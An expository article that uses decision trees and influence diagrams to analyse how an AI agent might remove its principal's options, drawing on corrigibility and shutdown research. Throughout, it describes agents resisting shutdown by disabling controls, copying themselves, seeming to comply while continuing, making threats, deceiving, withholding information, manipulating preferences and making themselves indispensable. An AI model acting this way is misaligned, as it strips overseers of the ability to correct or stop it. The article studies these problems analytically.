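# How sequential decision models represent an agent removing a principal's future options

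## Decision trees in which an agent moves first and its principal chooses later

Sequential decision theory studies choices made in a series, where an early choice can change what is possible later. In one such problem, an *agent* moves first on behalf of a *principal*, a person or body who may later want to correct it. The agent's move may remove some of the principal's options before the principal gets to choose. For example, a builder who pours the foundations before the client has approved the drawings removes some of the client's design options.

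The problem has drawn particular attention in research on artificial intelligence (AI), where the agent is a computer system and the principal is whoever built or runs it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list ways a sufficiently capable system could keep its programmers from switching it off: disable the shutdown code, block the shutdown button, manipulate the programmers into not pressing it, or build new systems that have no button. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again based on what they did. The agent's first action can change both how likely the programmers are to press the button and what pressing it does.

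### Trees, strategies and expected utility

A *decision tree* is a drawing of such a situation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines its parts. At a *choice node*, drawn as a square, someone picks the branch to follow. At a *chance node*, drawn as a circle, an event determines the branch, with a fixed probability for each. Every path ends in an *outcome*. A *strategy* specifies an action at every choice node in the tree, or the odds with which to pick among several. A tree and a strategy together yield a *lottery*, which is a probability for each outcome. Each tree therefore has a set of lotteries, one for each strategy available at its first node.

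To compare lotteries we need a *utility function* u, which gives each outcome a number. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. The value of a tree t is the expected utility of the best lottery in its set L(t):

u(t) = max of u(l) over all lotteries l in L(t)

The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so a utility of 10 means nothing by itself. Changing the scale preserves the ratios between differences, so a loss of 4 is still ten times as large as a loss of 0.4 after both are converted. Tarsney admits that treating agents as maximisers of expected utility is a substantive assumption, and is sceptical of one common argument for it, that optimisation would weed out other agents. The assumption still leaves agents' goals open, since it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

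The part of a decision tree below any node is a smaller tree with its own set of lotteries, so choosing a branch means choosing a subtree. In Tarsney's trees, one agent makes all the choices, and it takes the subtree whose set contains the best lottery, regardless of the other options and its earlier choices. If the later choice nodes belong to the principal instead, the agent's first move still selects a subtree, but the lotteries in it are now the ones the principal can bring about. These lotteries are the principal's *option set*, which the agent has fixed before the principal chooses anything. When planning, the agent treats the principal's choice as a chance event. Soares and colleagues model it this way, with a probability of a button press for each first action.

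Anyone who moves early has to predict the later moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens on his way home to Ithaca. He can order his crew to tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation. Or he can sail free and choose, when he hears the singing, between staying on the island and going home with his dignity intact. A naive planner assumes he can follow any path through the tree, so he sails free. A sophisticated planner works backwards from the last choice, sees that the song will change what he wants, and rules out sailing free and then going home, so he has the crew tie him to the mast.

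A principal who will choose the available option it values most cannot be made worse off by having one more, since the maximum over a larger set is at least as high as the maximum over a smaller one. The main exception is a case like that of Ulysses, who gains by removing an option from his later self because he expects that self to misuse it.

### Markov decision processes and influence diagrams

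A *Markov decision process* replaces branching paths with states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and the action together determine how probable each next state is. In the version in *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), every state s carries a reward R(s), a policy π names an action for each state, and each step into the future shrinks rewards by a factor β, at least 0 and below 1. The value of a policy is then

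V_π(s) = R(s) + β × the sum over next states t of Pr(s, π(s), t) × V_π(t)

and an optimal policy does at least as well as any other from every state. A finite tree becomes such a process if each node turns into a state and only the outcomes carry reward (all at the same depth, or the discount will favour the early ones). The future depends only on the current state, however the agent got there, so whether the stop control still works has to be part of the state's description. A lost option shows up as a state that no policy can reach any more. There is only one controller, and if that is the agent, the modeller has to write the principal's behaviour into the transition probabilities. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) works in this setting. Tarsney chose trees partly to get away from its assumption that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards: a tree allows any utility function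 over final outcomes.

An *influence diagram* has one node for each variable, whereas a decision tree has one for each situation that might arise. Nielsen and Jensen (2013), in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, use circles for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. An arrow into a chance node means its probabilities depend on the variable the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision node means the decision-maker knows that variable when choosing, and an arrow into a utility node means the utility depends on it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, draw the shutdown problem as a chain of five nodes: the agent's first decision, the human's request, the agent's second decision, whether the system has actually shut down, and the human's utility. Shutdown has its own node, so the diagram can represent an agent that obeys the request but has already created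 subagents that keep running. An influence diagram shows which variables depend on which, but not the numerical probabilities or utilities, so it can hide important differences between agents. For example, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) contains a diagram of three steps of a Markov decision process that fits both the agent with the proposed safety layer and the baseline agent.

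Moves along any one branch of a decision tree follow a single sequence, and a traditional influence diagram also requires a single time order for all its decisions. Nielsen and Jensen's partial influence diagrams leave some decisions unordered and count as well defined when every admissible order gives the same optimal strategies. In *Unconstrained Influence Diagrams*, Jensen and Vomlelová (2013) make the order part of what the decision-maker has to work out. Their example is a king who must set his daughter's suitor three tasks and may start a war or retire at any time, but cannot start a war after retiring. A tree could represent the king's problem, but trees grow exponentially with the number of variables.

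A decision tree represents a removed option as a missing branch. In a standard influence diagram, each decision keeps its full list of alternatives throughout, so the modeller has to represent the removed option as a choice that no longer has any effect. But Carey (2024) points out in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that when a variable exists on only some branches of a tree, the effect of intervening on another variable may be undefined.

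### A running example

Suppose an agent has a plan, and the principal will later choose one of three options: *Go* (let the plan run), *Redirect* (put the agent to a different use) or *Stop*. The value of each option to the principal depends on which of three cases holds. In case 1, the plan is good. In case 2, the plan is harmful but redirecting the agent would work well. In case 3, even redirecting the agent does harm.

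| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Go | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Redirect | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent moves first. The principal then learns which case holds and chooses from the options the agent's move has left. In the tree, a chance node sits between the agent's choice node and the principal's.

With all three options available, the principal picks Go in case 1, Redirect in case 2 and Stop in case 3, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.8. The expected values for the smaller sets that still contain Go are as follows.

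| Option set | Choice in cases 1, 2 and 3 | Expected utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Redirect, Stop | Go, Redirect, Stop | 7.8 | none |
| Go, Redirect | Go, Redirect, Redirect | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| Go, Stop | Go, Stop, Stop | 6 | 1.8 |
| Go | Go, Go, Go | 2 | 5.8 |

Removing Stop alone lowers the principal's expected value by only 0.4, from 7.8 to 7.4, because Stop matters only in case 3, which is unlikely, and Redirect still limits the damage there to −4. Removing Redirect alone lowers the expected value by 1.8, to 6, though Stop still holds the result at 0 in case 2. Removing both lowers it by 5.8, to 2, because each option partly substitutes for the other, and without either the principal gets −10 in both bad cases. Someone who valued each option separately, assuming the other was still available, would count a total loss of 2.2 and miss 3.6 of the damage. Once an agent has removed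 Redirect, removing Stop as well lowers the expected value by 4, ten times as much as removing Stop alone.

The principal's expected utility depends heavily on the position of the chance node. If the principal had to choose before learning the case, its best choice among all three options would be Redirect, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.6. Carey defines the *value of information* as the difference between the best expected utility with an observation and the best without it. Here it is 5.2, nearly as much as the two controls are worth together.

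The figures also assume that the principal chooses well. A principal who always stops gets 0 from the full set and would have done better with Go as the only option. The figures also depend on a single utility function. A principal with other aims would value the same lost options differently, so ranking option sets when nobody knows the principal's aims is a separate problem.

### Corrigibility

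An agent that leaves the principal's means of correction alone has part of what Soares and colleagues call *corrigibility*. An agent is corrigible, in their informal account, if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set out four requirements as a minimum:

1. It must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
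3. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It must see to it that the programmers can still correct it or switch it off later, including after it has rewritten itself or built other systems. Any new agent that it makes has to be corrigible too.

The same paper also lists five conditions that a utility function should meet for the agent to behave well around a shutdown button. Nayebi (2026) restates them as the definition of corrigibility. The five conditions are narrower than the four requirements, which also cover repairs and changes to the agent short of shutdown.

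All four requirements apply to the running example to some degree. The first requires the agent to leave Redirect and Stop working and to comply when the principal uses them. The third covers losses that the agent did not cause. If Stop fails by accident, an agent that repairs it gives the principal back 0.4, or 4 if Redirect has failed as well. The second, which concerns deception, is harder to see in the tree because deception need not remove a branch. If the agent convinces the principal that case 1 always holds, the principal will choose Go every time and get 2, the same as if Go were its only option. Carey and Everitt note a further difficulty, that this requirement concerns what the agent *attempts*. The tree's moves and probabilities do not represent an intention to deceive.

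The fourth requirement is the broadest, because an agent can violate it while obeying every order it receives. Suppose the agent first hands the plan to a new system that takes orders from no one. The principal then learns that case 2 holds and tells the agent to stop. The agent stops at once, but the new system continues the plan, and the principal gets −10. The agent's first move had already cut the value of the principal's position from 7.8 to 2 before the principal learned which case held.

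## What counts as removing an option

The most obvious way for an agent to remove the principal's Stop option is to destroy the stop control, but it can achieve much the same effect with the control intact. *The shutdown problem*, a paper about agents that resist being switched off, lists disabling the off-switch alongside making promises, making threats, copying itself to new servers and blocking access to the power source. These actions change different parts of the decision tree, and only counting branches will miss most of them.

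| What the agent does | Example | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the branch | It destroys the stop control | The principal's choice node has one branch fewer |
| Cuts the command's effect | It copies itself to another server before the order comes | The branch for Stop remains but leads to the same outcome as Go |
| Makes the option costly | It threatens to do damage if stopped | The branch remains, with a lower utility at its end |
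| Withholds information | It hides which case holds | Every branch remains, but the principal has to pick the same one in all cases |
| Changes what the principal wants or asks for | It talks the principal into caring only about the plan | The tree stays as it was, but the principal ranks the outcomes differently |

An agent *removes an option* if, after its move, the principal's option set lacks an option it would have contained under a stated *baseline*, the course of events with which we compare the move. The last row is a doubtful case because the principal could still choose Stop but no longer wants to.

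### Commands that no longer work

A shutdown command can fail at several points. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to shut down, ignore the request, or appear to comply and carry on in a new chat window. Their diagram therefore has separate nodes for the request, the agent's response and the actual shutdown. Separating the last two lets the model represent a chatbot that appears to comply but keeps running. The model can also represent a plug that the human can pull, where the request causes the shutdown directly, whatever the agent decides.

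The separation also affects what obedience means. Carey and Everitt call an agent obedient if the system is certain to shut down when someone sets the request to "shut down" from outside the model, however much the agent has changed the likelihood of such a request. A test based only on the requests users actually make would pass a chatbot that talks every user out of asking it to shut down.

A control that only appears to work can be worse for the principal than a missing one. In the running example, deleting Stop lowers expected utility by 0.4, because in case 3 the principal uses Redirect instead and gets −4. If Stop only appears to work, the principal presses it in case 3, the plan continues, and the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.8, a loss of 1. A principal that knows the control is unreliable can avoid this mistake, but it will prefer Stop to Redirect in case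 3 only if Stop works more than 60% of the time. An agent that lowers the reliability to 60% has therefore removed all of the control's value.

### Costs, threats and promises

Suppose instead that Stop works, but using it lowers the principal's utility by c in every case. With all three options available, the principal still stops in case 3 as long as c is below 4, and its expected utility falls by 0.1 × c. If c is 4 or more, it redirects instead and the loss stays at 0.4, as if the agent had deleted Stop. If Redirect has already gone, the principal needs Stop in two cases, and will use it rather than let the plan run as long as c is below 10. How large c must be to have the same effect as removing an option therefore depends on what else the principal can do and on its aims, since a principal who minded the harm in case 3 more would accept a larger c to prevent it.

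A threat lowers the value of stopping the plan, while a promise that the agent keeps raises the value of letting it run. A principal who knows the facts and accepts such a promise is better off than before. A promise that the agent breaks is a deception, and it works by changing the principal's beliefs.

### Withheld information

If the agent leaves all three controls available without penalty but hides which case holds, the principal has to make the same choice in all three cases. It picks Redirect, worth 2.6, over Go at 2 and Stop at 0, whereas an informed principal would get 7.8. Every branch remains, but the principal has fewer strategies. An informed principal can choose any of the three options in each of the three cases, which makes 27 strategies, and hiding the case leaves only the three that choose the same option every time. Since an option set consists of the lotteries a party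 can bring about, withholding information literally removes options.

Some facts matter far more than others. In the next table, the principal learns only part of the truth.

| What the principal learns | Best choice | Expected utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which case holds | Go, Redirect and Stop in cases 1, 2 and 3 | 7.8 | none |
| Only whether it is case 1 | Go if so, otherwise Redirect | 7.4 | 0.4 |
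| Only whether it is case 2 | Redirect if so, otherwise Go | 6.8 | 1 |
| Only whether it is case 3 | Stop if so, otherwise Go or Redirect | 3 | 4.8 |
| Nothing | Redirect | 2.6 | 5.2 |

An agent that admits the plan is bad but hides how bad leaves the principal 0.4 worse off, the same as if it had deleted Stop, because the principal never finds out when to use it. If the agent hides everything, the principal would never choose Stop, so deleting it then causes no further loss, and deleting Redirect lowers the principal's value by only 0.6, from 2.6 to 2. Anyone who measured the loss only after the agent had hidden the information would therefore conclude that the controls hardly mattered.

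It is less clear how much an agent has to tell the principal. An agent clearly removes an option if it keeps the principal from learning information the principal would otherwise have learned. If only the agent could have known the information, its silence doesn't change the principal's position, and whether that silence counts as a removal depends on the baseline.

### Changed wishes

To represent an agent that influences the principal's wishes, we need a model in which wishes can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to allow this. Each action affects both the next state of the world and the human's next "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. In one example, an AI system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy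 theories. Bob initially rates an exposure at −100, but he rates it at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. No policy is optimal under both reward functions. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the human could come to have.

The running example can show the same split. Suppose the agent persuades the principal to value the plan for its own sake, so that Go is now worth 10 to it in every case. The principal still knows which case holds, and all three options still work, but it now chooses Go every time. That choice is worth 10 by its new standards, more than the 7.8 it could have had before, but only 2 by its old standards, a loss of 5.8. The tree doesn't determine which standards to use when judging whether the agent helped the principal. Carroll and colleagues found that attaching a different story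 to the same mathematical structure can make the influence look welcome, so the structure alone may not settle which standards are right.

Carey and Everitt argue that an agent that met their conditions for safety could not escape shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. It could still, for example, cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided the combined result was good enough that a well-informed human would not want to switch it off.

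### Baselines

One objection is that every action removes some option. If an agent burns a litre of fuel, no one else can burn it, and if it waits, it uses up time. If this counts as removing options, every agent does it constantly, and the description doesn't distinguish one agent from another.

Whether an agent's conduct counts as removing an option depends on the baseline, since many options would have been lost anyway. The three most common baselines are the state of things before the act, what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and a world in which the agent was never switched on. They can give very different results for the same conduct. Suppose the agent has started the plan, which now runs by itself, and the controls for Redirect and Stop depend on a battery the agent is supposed to recharge. The agent lets the battery go flat, so only Go remains, with an expected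 utility of 2. Without the agent there would have been no plan, an outcome we can value at 0, the same as Stop.

| Baseline | What the principal has under it | Verdict on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The state before the battery ran down | All three options, worth 7.8 | A loss of 5.8 |
| The agent does nothing from then on | Go alone, worth 2 | No loss |
| Nobody ever switched the agent on | No plan, worth 0 | A gain of 2 |

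The agent appears blameless when compared with inaction, because its fault was failing to act. It appears beneficial when compared with a world without it, although in cases 2 and 3 the principal gets −10 where it would have had 0 and can no longer change that. Comparing the sets of available outcomes, rather than their expected utilities, would still reveal a loss, because "no plan" was available in the world without the agent and now isn't.

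Comparing outcomes with the state before the act gives the sensible answer here, but it also penalises the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so agents penalised for departing from that state learned to take the sushi off the belt.

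The inaction baseline avoids this, since the customer would have eaten anyway, but it can lead an agent to undo its own useful work. In another of their simulations, a vase on the belt will break unless the agent lifts it off, and the agent earns a reward for doing so. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it departs from the baseline. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an agent could repair a broken stop control and then break it again, and a comparison with inaction from the start would show no loss.

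Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each step with what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action. Breaking the repaired control then counts as removing an option. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a case that this comparison handles badly. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise comparison penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door and gives it no credit for closing the door afterwards. They also point out that doing nothing can be disastrous. If the agent is driving a car on a highway, the inaction baseline is likely to be a crash, so an agent that permanently locked the passengers out of the controls could still compare well.

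The highway example also shows why "does nothing" and "was never switched on" are different baselines. With no agent in the car, a human would have been driving. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can change its surroundings, and people who rely on a system stop doing things for themselves. To use the "never switched on" baseline, we have to decide what the principal would have done instead. Perhaps it would have switched on a worse agent with no stop control, and by that standard an agent that destroys its own stop control has removed no options. We could assume that the principal manages on its own for some period, such as a month, but that is a judgment about what makes a fair comparison, which can't be settled by facts alone.

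For the flat battery, the fair comparison is surely an agent that does its job. More generally, it seems right for the baseline to reflect what the principal could reasonably expect of the agent. This requires a judgement about the agent's duties, which has to come from outside the decision tree. Lindner and colleagues suggest something close to this for cars, a default policy that experts know to be safe, but say that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible.

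Even a good baseline doesn't fully answer the objection that removals are everywhere. Many real environments are chaotic, so a small action now changes every later detail, whatever baseline we use. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent penalised for all such differences would hardly act at all, and that the problem would get worse as the agent got better at prediction. Describing the world more coarsely helps only somewhat, because coarse descriptions still include things like changes in the weather. The trivial losses differ from the serious ones in their value. An agent whose movements lead to a hurricane does serious harm, unlike one that turns a cloudy afternoon sunny. In the same way, the principal loses nothing of value when the agent removes an option they would never have used. I would grant the objector that removals are everywhere, since most of them do almost no harm.

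### Agents that the principal cannot afford to stop

An agent can obey every order and tell the principal everything, yet still make switching it off very harmful. Carey and Everitt describe this as a loophole, in which the agent makes itself indispensable so that a well-informed human has no reason to ask for shutdown. They mention a system that runs an electricity network, where a sudden shutdown may be dangerous. In the running example, suppose Stop now yields −12 in every case and Redirect is no longer available. The principal knows this and lets the plan run even in cases 2 and 3, because −10 is better than −12.

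It is hard to say whether the agent has removed Stop, because the control still works and the principal has good reasons not to use it. People miss any useful system when it goes, but an agent that only becomes more useful raises the value of Go and leaves Stop at 0. Here the value of Stop has fallen from 0 to −12, so the principal has lost an outcome it used to have, even if it willingly keeps the agent running. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the engineers who used to run the network by hand retired because the agent did the work better, the agent's success lowered the value of Stop, and whether that counts as removing the option again depends on the baseline.

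Carey and Everitt close the loophole by requiring that shutdown have an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is whatever level the modeller regards as neutral. However, an agent could meet this requirement even if stopping were very bad in case 3, the only case in which the principal wants to stop. If Stop were worth 2 in cases 1 and 2 and −10 in case 3, its expected utility would still be 0.8. Carey and Everitt also say that shutdown should ideally include responsibly returning control to the user. An agent that kept such a handover possible would give the principal a much better option than just switching it off.

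### Past, present and future principals

So far the principal has chosen only once, but real principals give orders repeatedly, and those orders can conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it removes an option she now wants, although she earlier asked it to do so.

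The usual view is that an agent should follow its principal's latest order, and the simplest argument for it is that the principal knows more now than before. In the running example, an order given after the principal has learned the case is worth far more than one given earlier. But principals also forget things, and the agent may have misled them since the earlier order. The same argument would also favor waiting for tomorrow's order over obeying today's, because the principal will probably know still more by then. An agent that refused to stop today because its principal might change their mind tomorrow would be impossible to correct.

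A narrower version rests on the fact that today's principal can know what it ordered yesterday and decide to revoke it, whereas yesterday's principal could only guess at today's order. Similarly, in law, a later law repeals an earlier one that conflicts with it. This version explains the ordinary case, in which the principal has changed its mind. It works less well for Alice, who foresaw the later request and tried to overrule it in advance, or for a principal who has forgotten the first order.

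The most convincing argument for letting later orders prevail is that the principal could never correct a mistake if old orders could always outweigh new ones. An agent that gave every order equal weight would need 101 orders to stop after 100 daily orders to continue. But this argument supports a weaker conclusion than the usual view. It requires a later order to prevail within a reasonable time, which allows a short delay or a cooling-off period that the principal has chosen. It also does not show that only the present principal matters. Every order is in the past by the time the agent carries it out, so an agent that served only the present moment would do nothing.

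The question is harder because the agent can influence who the principal becomes. Carroll and colleagues consider an agent that maximises the human's satisfaction as felt at each moment. In Bob's case, the first exposure to conspiracy theories gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives +100, so over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. Deferring to the future principal has the same flaw. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health until she was truly satisfied with eating badly.

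Siding with the past principal removes that incentive but creates another. If the system learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist and then optimises for them, its best policy is to keep him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

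One compromise would let the present principal revoke old orders but discount any change of mind the agent caused, judged against what the principal would have wanted had the agent done nothing. This has the same faults as the inaction baseline. An agent held strictly to it could not teach the principal philosophy, because the principal might learn something and change its mind. It also could not protect the principal from someone else's manipulation, since the manipulation would have succeeded had the agent done nothing. An agent that instead serves the whole person over time has to decide what the person really wants when the orders conflict, and it may decide that today's order to stop doesn't reflect that. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should optimise when preferences change. Each either led to undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious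 that in many settings the only acceptable policy was to do nothing.

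## Ranking sets of options without knowing what the principal will want

The losses so far, such as the 0.4 for deleting Stop, were calculated from one known utility function. An agent may have to act before anyone knows what the principal will want, and its choice may determine which options the principal has left. Some option sets are better than others whatever the principal turns out to want, but for many pairs, which set is better depends on the principal's aims or on the facts of the case.

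### Inclusion and flexibility

The simplest ranking is the *inclusion order*, in which one option set is at least as large as another only if it contains every option in the other. The running example has seven non-empty option sets, which make 21 pairs. The inclusion order ranks 12 of these pairs and leaves nine unranked, including the pair {Go, Redirect} and {Go, Stop}.

The conclusion that a larger set is never worse requires a further assumption. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers a person who chooses a set now and will later pick one object from it. Its axiom, *preference for flexibility*, is that a set is at least as good as each of its subsets. The paper also allows two sets combined to be strictly better than either alone. Someone who already knew what she would pick would not rank them that way, because one of the two sets would already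 contain her favourite object. In the running example, {Go, Redirect} and {Go, Stop} combined are better than either alone because the principal does not yet know which case holds.

Kreps proved that people who rank sets in this way act as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a set A then has the form

V(A) = sum over possible future tastes s of [max of u_s(x) over all x in A]

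where u_s gives the value of each object under taste s, scaled by how likely that taste is. Adding an object to A cannot lower any of the maxima, so it cannot lower the sum.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's model to sets of lotteries, with each possible future taste represented as an expected-utility preference. This makes the list of possible tastes essentially unique, which it was not in Kreps's model. We can therefore infer from how people rank sets which future tastes they consider possible.

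### The dominance order

The inclusion order ignores whether anyone would miss an option that a set lacks. Under the *dominance order*, set A is at least as good as set B if, for every utility function under consideration, the best lottery in A has at least as much expected utility as the best lottery in B.

If we allow every utility function, a finite set of lotteries A dominates another finite set B, meaning that A is at least as good as B for every expected-utility maximiser, exactly when the convex hull of A contains the convex hull of B. The *convex hull* of a set of lotteries consists of those lotteries and all their mixtures, where a mixture picks among them at random with fixed odds.

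Suppose first that A's hull contains B's. Then every lottery b in B is a mixture of lotteries in A. The expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A therefore contains a lottery at least as good as b, whatever the utility function.

Now suppose some lottery b in B lies outside A's hull. We can picture lotteries as points in a space with one axis for the probability of each outcome. A's hull is a solid with flat faces, so a flat plane fits between it and b. The plane gives a list of weights, one for each outcome, for which the weighted sum of probabilities is higher at b than anywhere in the hull. If we read the weights as utilities, b has more expected utility than anything in A, so a principal with those utilities would be better off with B. This step is the hyperplane separation theorem, which Tarsney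 also uses in his proofs about power.

So an agent can remove a fifty-fifty mixture of two options without harming any principal of this kind, as long as both options remain. If the options are worth 10 and 4, the mixture is worth 7, and the principal would take the 10. If both are worth the same, the mixture is worth no more than either. Ergin and Sarver (2005), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, make this an axiom, which they call *indifference to randomization*. The axiom can fail for people who don't maximise expected utility. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients may prefer drawing lots to choosing a patient herself. But she can usually toss her own coin, so the agent harms her only if it removes every fair way of drawing lots.

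In the running example, the dominance order ranks no more pairs than the inclusion order if we allow every utility function. Each option leads to its own outcomes, so whichever option an agent removes, some possible principal would have wanted it most. We can rank more pairs only by ruling out some possible principals. If we knew that Redirect was at least as good as Stop in all three cases, {Go, Redirect} would dominate {Go, Stop}. This condition fails for the principal in the example, because in case 3 Redirect gives −4 and Stop gives 0.

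Hamel and Löhne (2024), in *Multiple stage stochastic linear programming with multiple objectives*, show how to compare sets of options when we know only part of the decision-maker's preferences. They count set A as at least as good as set B if, for every member of B, some member of A is at least as good. To check this, we can enlarge each set by adding everything that is no better than one of its members, then see whether A's enlarged set contains B's. The enlarged set differs from the convex hull because it adds worse options, with or without mixtures.

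Their example is a newspaper seller who cares about both money and free time, and who may change her mind during the day about how to trade them off. If she buys 100 copies of one paper in the morning, she can earn €250 in 100 minutes. If she also buys 100 copies of a second paper, she can still do that, because its publisher takes back unsold copies at full price. She can also work longer and earn more if she later decides she wants the money. The two purchases are equally good for the preference she had in the morning, so an agent that buys papers for her and considers only that preference has no reason to choose the one that leaves her more options.

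### Freedom and power over others

When several people's wishes determine the outcome, each person's options depend on what the others do. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) study such cases using *mechanisms*, rules that turn everyone's reported preferences into an outcome, as a voting system does. They consider only *strategy-proof* mechanisms, in which no one can do better by misreporting their preferences. A participant's *menu* is the set of outcomes she could bring about by changing her own report while everyone else's stayed the same. In a yes-or-no vote, her menu is {Yes, No} if her vote is decisive. Otherwise it contains only the result the others have settled.

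Basteck and Lojkine distinguish a participant's *freedom*, her menu of outcomes that matter to her, from her *power over others*, her menu of outcomes that matter to them. Suppose three people take turns choosing one of the objects a, b and c, and the second and third both like a best and c least. The first person can have any object. Her choice also determines whether the second person gets a or b, even if she doesn't think about the second person.

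An agent that moves before its principal can control which options the principal has left. If the agent takes a, the principal chooses from b and c, and if the agent takes b, the principal chooses from a and c. Neither set contains the other, so we cannot use set inclusion to determine which of the agent's choices leaves the principal better off.

Their Lemma 1 compares two strategy-proof mechanisms from one participant's point of view. She does at least as well under the first mechanism at every preference profile (every combination of preferences the participants might have) if and only if, whatever the others report, her menu under the first contains her menu under the second.

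A strategy-proof mechanism gives the participant the best item on her menu, so she cannot do worse when items are added to it. Conversely, suppose the second mechanism sometimes offers her an outcome z that the first does not. If z is her favourite outcome, the second mechanism gives it to her and the first gives her something she likes less, so the first is not at least as good at every profile.

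The lemma clarifies the case of an agent that decides everything for its principal but always guesses correctly what the principal wants. The principal fares well without any freedom, a position Basteck and Lojkine compare to that of a benevolent master's slave. If the agent would have done the same whatever the principal asked for, the principal's menu has only one item, and some principal with different wants would have done better with a choice. The principal therefore fares well only as long as the agent guesses correctly.

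The lemma assumes that the mechanism returns a single outcome for each set of reports and that truthful reporting is always optimal. Each menu takes the other participants' reports as fixed. The step from welfare back to menus also requires *top-richness*, meaning that any outcome could turn out to be the participant's unique favourite. Basteck and Lojkine illustrate this with a participant who always likes c least and whose favourite is either a or b. A mechanism that gives her whichever she prefers of a and b is better for her than one that always gives her c, although the menu {a, b} does not contain c. So an agent needs some knowledge of the principal's aims to tell which options it can safely remove.

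When options are scarce, it may be impossible to expand everyone's menu at once. Basteck and Lojkine study object-assignment rules that are efficient and that no group can manipulate. With four or more people, such a rule can minimize each person's power over any other or give everyone a completely free choice in at least some circumstances, but not both. An agent with several principals may therefore have to decide whose options to protect.

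### Choosing which control to keep

Suppose an agent in the running example has to give up either Redirect or Stop, perhaps because it only has enough power to maintain one control. The inclusion order does not determine which control to keep, and the better choice changes if we swap the probabilities of cases 2 and 3.

| Option set | Expected utility when cases 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | Expected utility when they have probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 |
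|---|---|---|
| Go, Redirect, Stop | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Go, Redirect | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Go, Stop | 6 | 6 |

If case 1 has a probability of 0.6, Stop becomes the better control to keep once the probability of case 3 exceeds 0.24. Different aims can also reverse the answer, even with the same probabilities. If the principal rated the harm in case 3 at −20 for both Go and Redirect, then under the original probabilities {Go, Redirect} would be worth 5.8 to it and {Go, Stop} would be worth 6.

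Keeping all three options is best in each of these calculations, so the agent should keep both controls if it can, even if it doesn't know the principal's aims. If it must give one up, it needs to learn more about the cases or the principal, or ask the principal to choose.

### Tarsney's four definitions of power

Tarsney studies how to predict the choices of an agent whose goals we don't know, and the same mathematics applies to a principal whose aims we don't know. He imagines that the agent's utility function is generated at random. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a function is, that every region of possible utility functions has some chance of containing the one drawn, and that the agent has zero chance of being indifferent between all outcomes.

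A *convergent instrumental goal* is something useful for a wide range of final goals. Tarsney distinguishes three senses in which power could be one. Suppose an agent must choose between two subtrees, one of which ranks higher on some measure of power. Power is a convergent goal in the weak sense if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked subtree as the other, in the strict sense if it is more likely to choose it, and in the absolute sense if it chooses it with probability 1. He then tests four definitions of power.

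| Definition | A subtree gives more power than another if | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Its lotteries include all of the other's and at least one more | More often than the other |
| Interiority | The other's lotteries all lie strictly inside its own set | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes of the other's lotteries | At least as often as the other |
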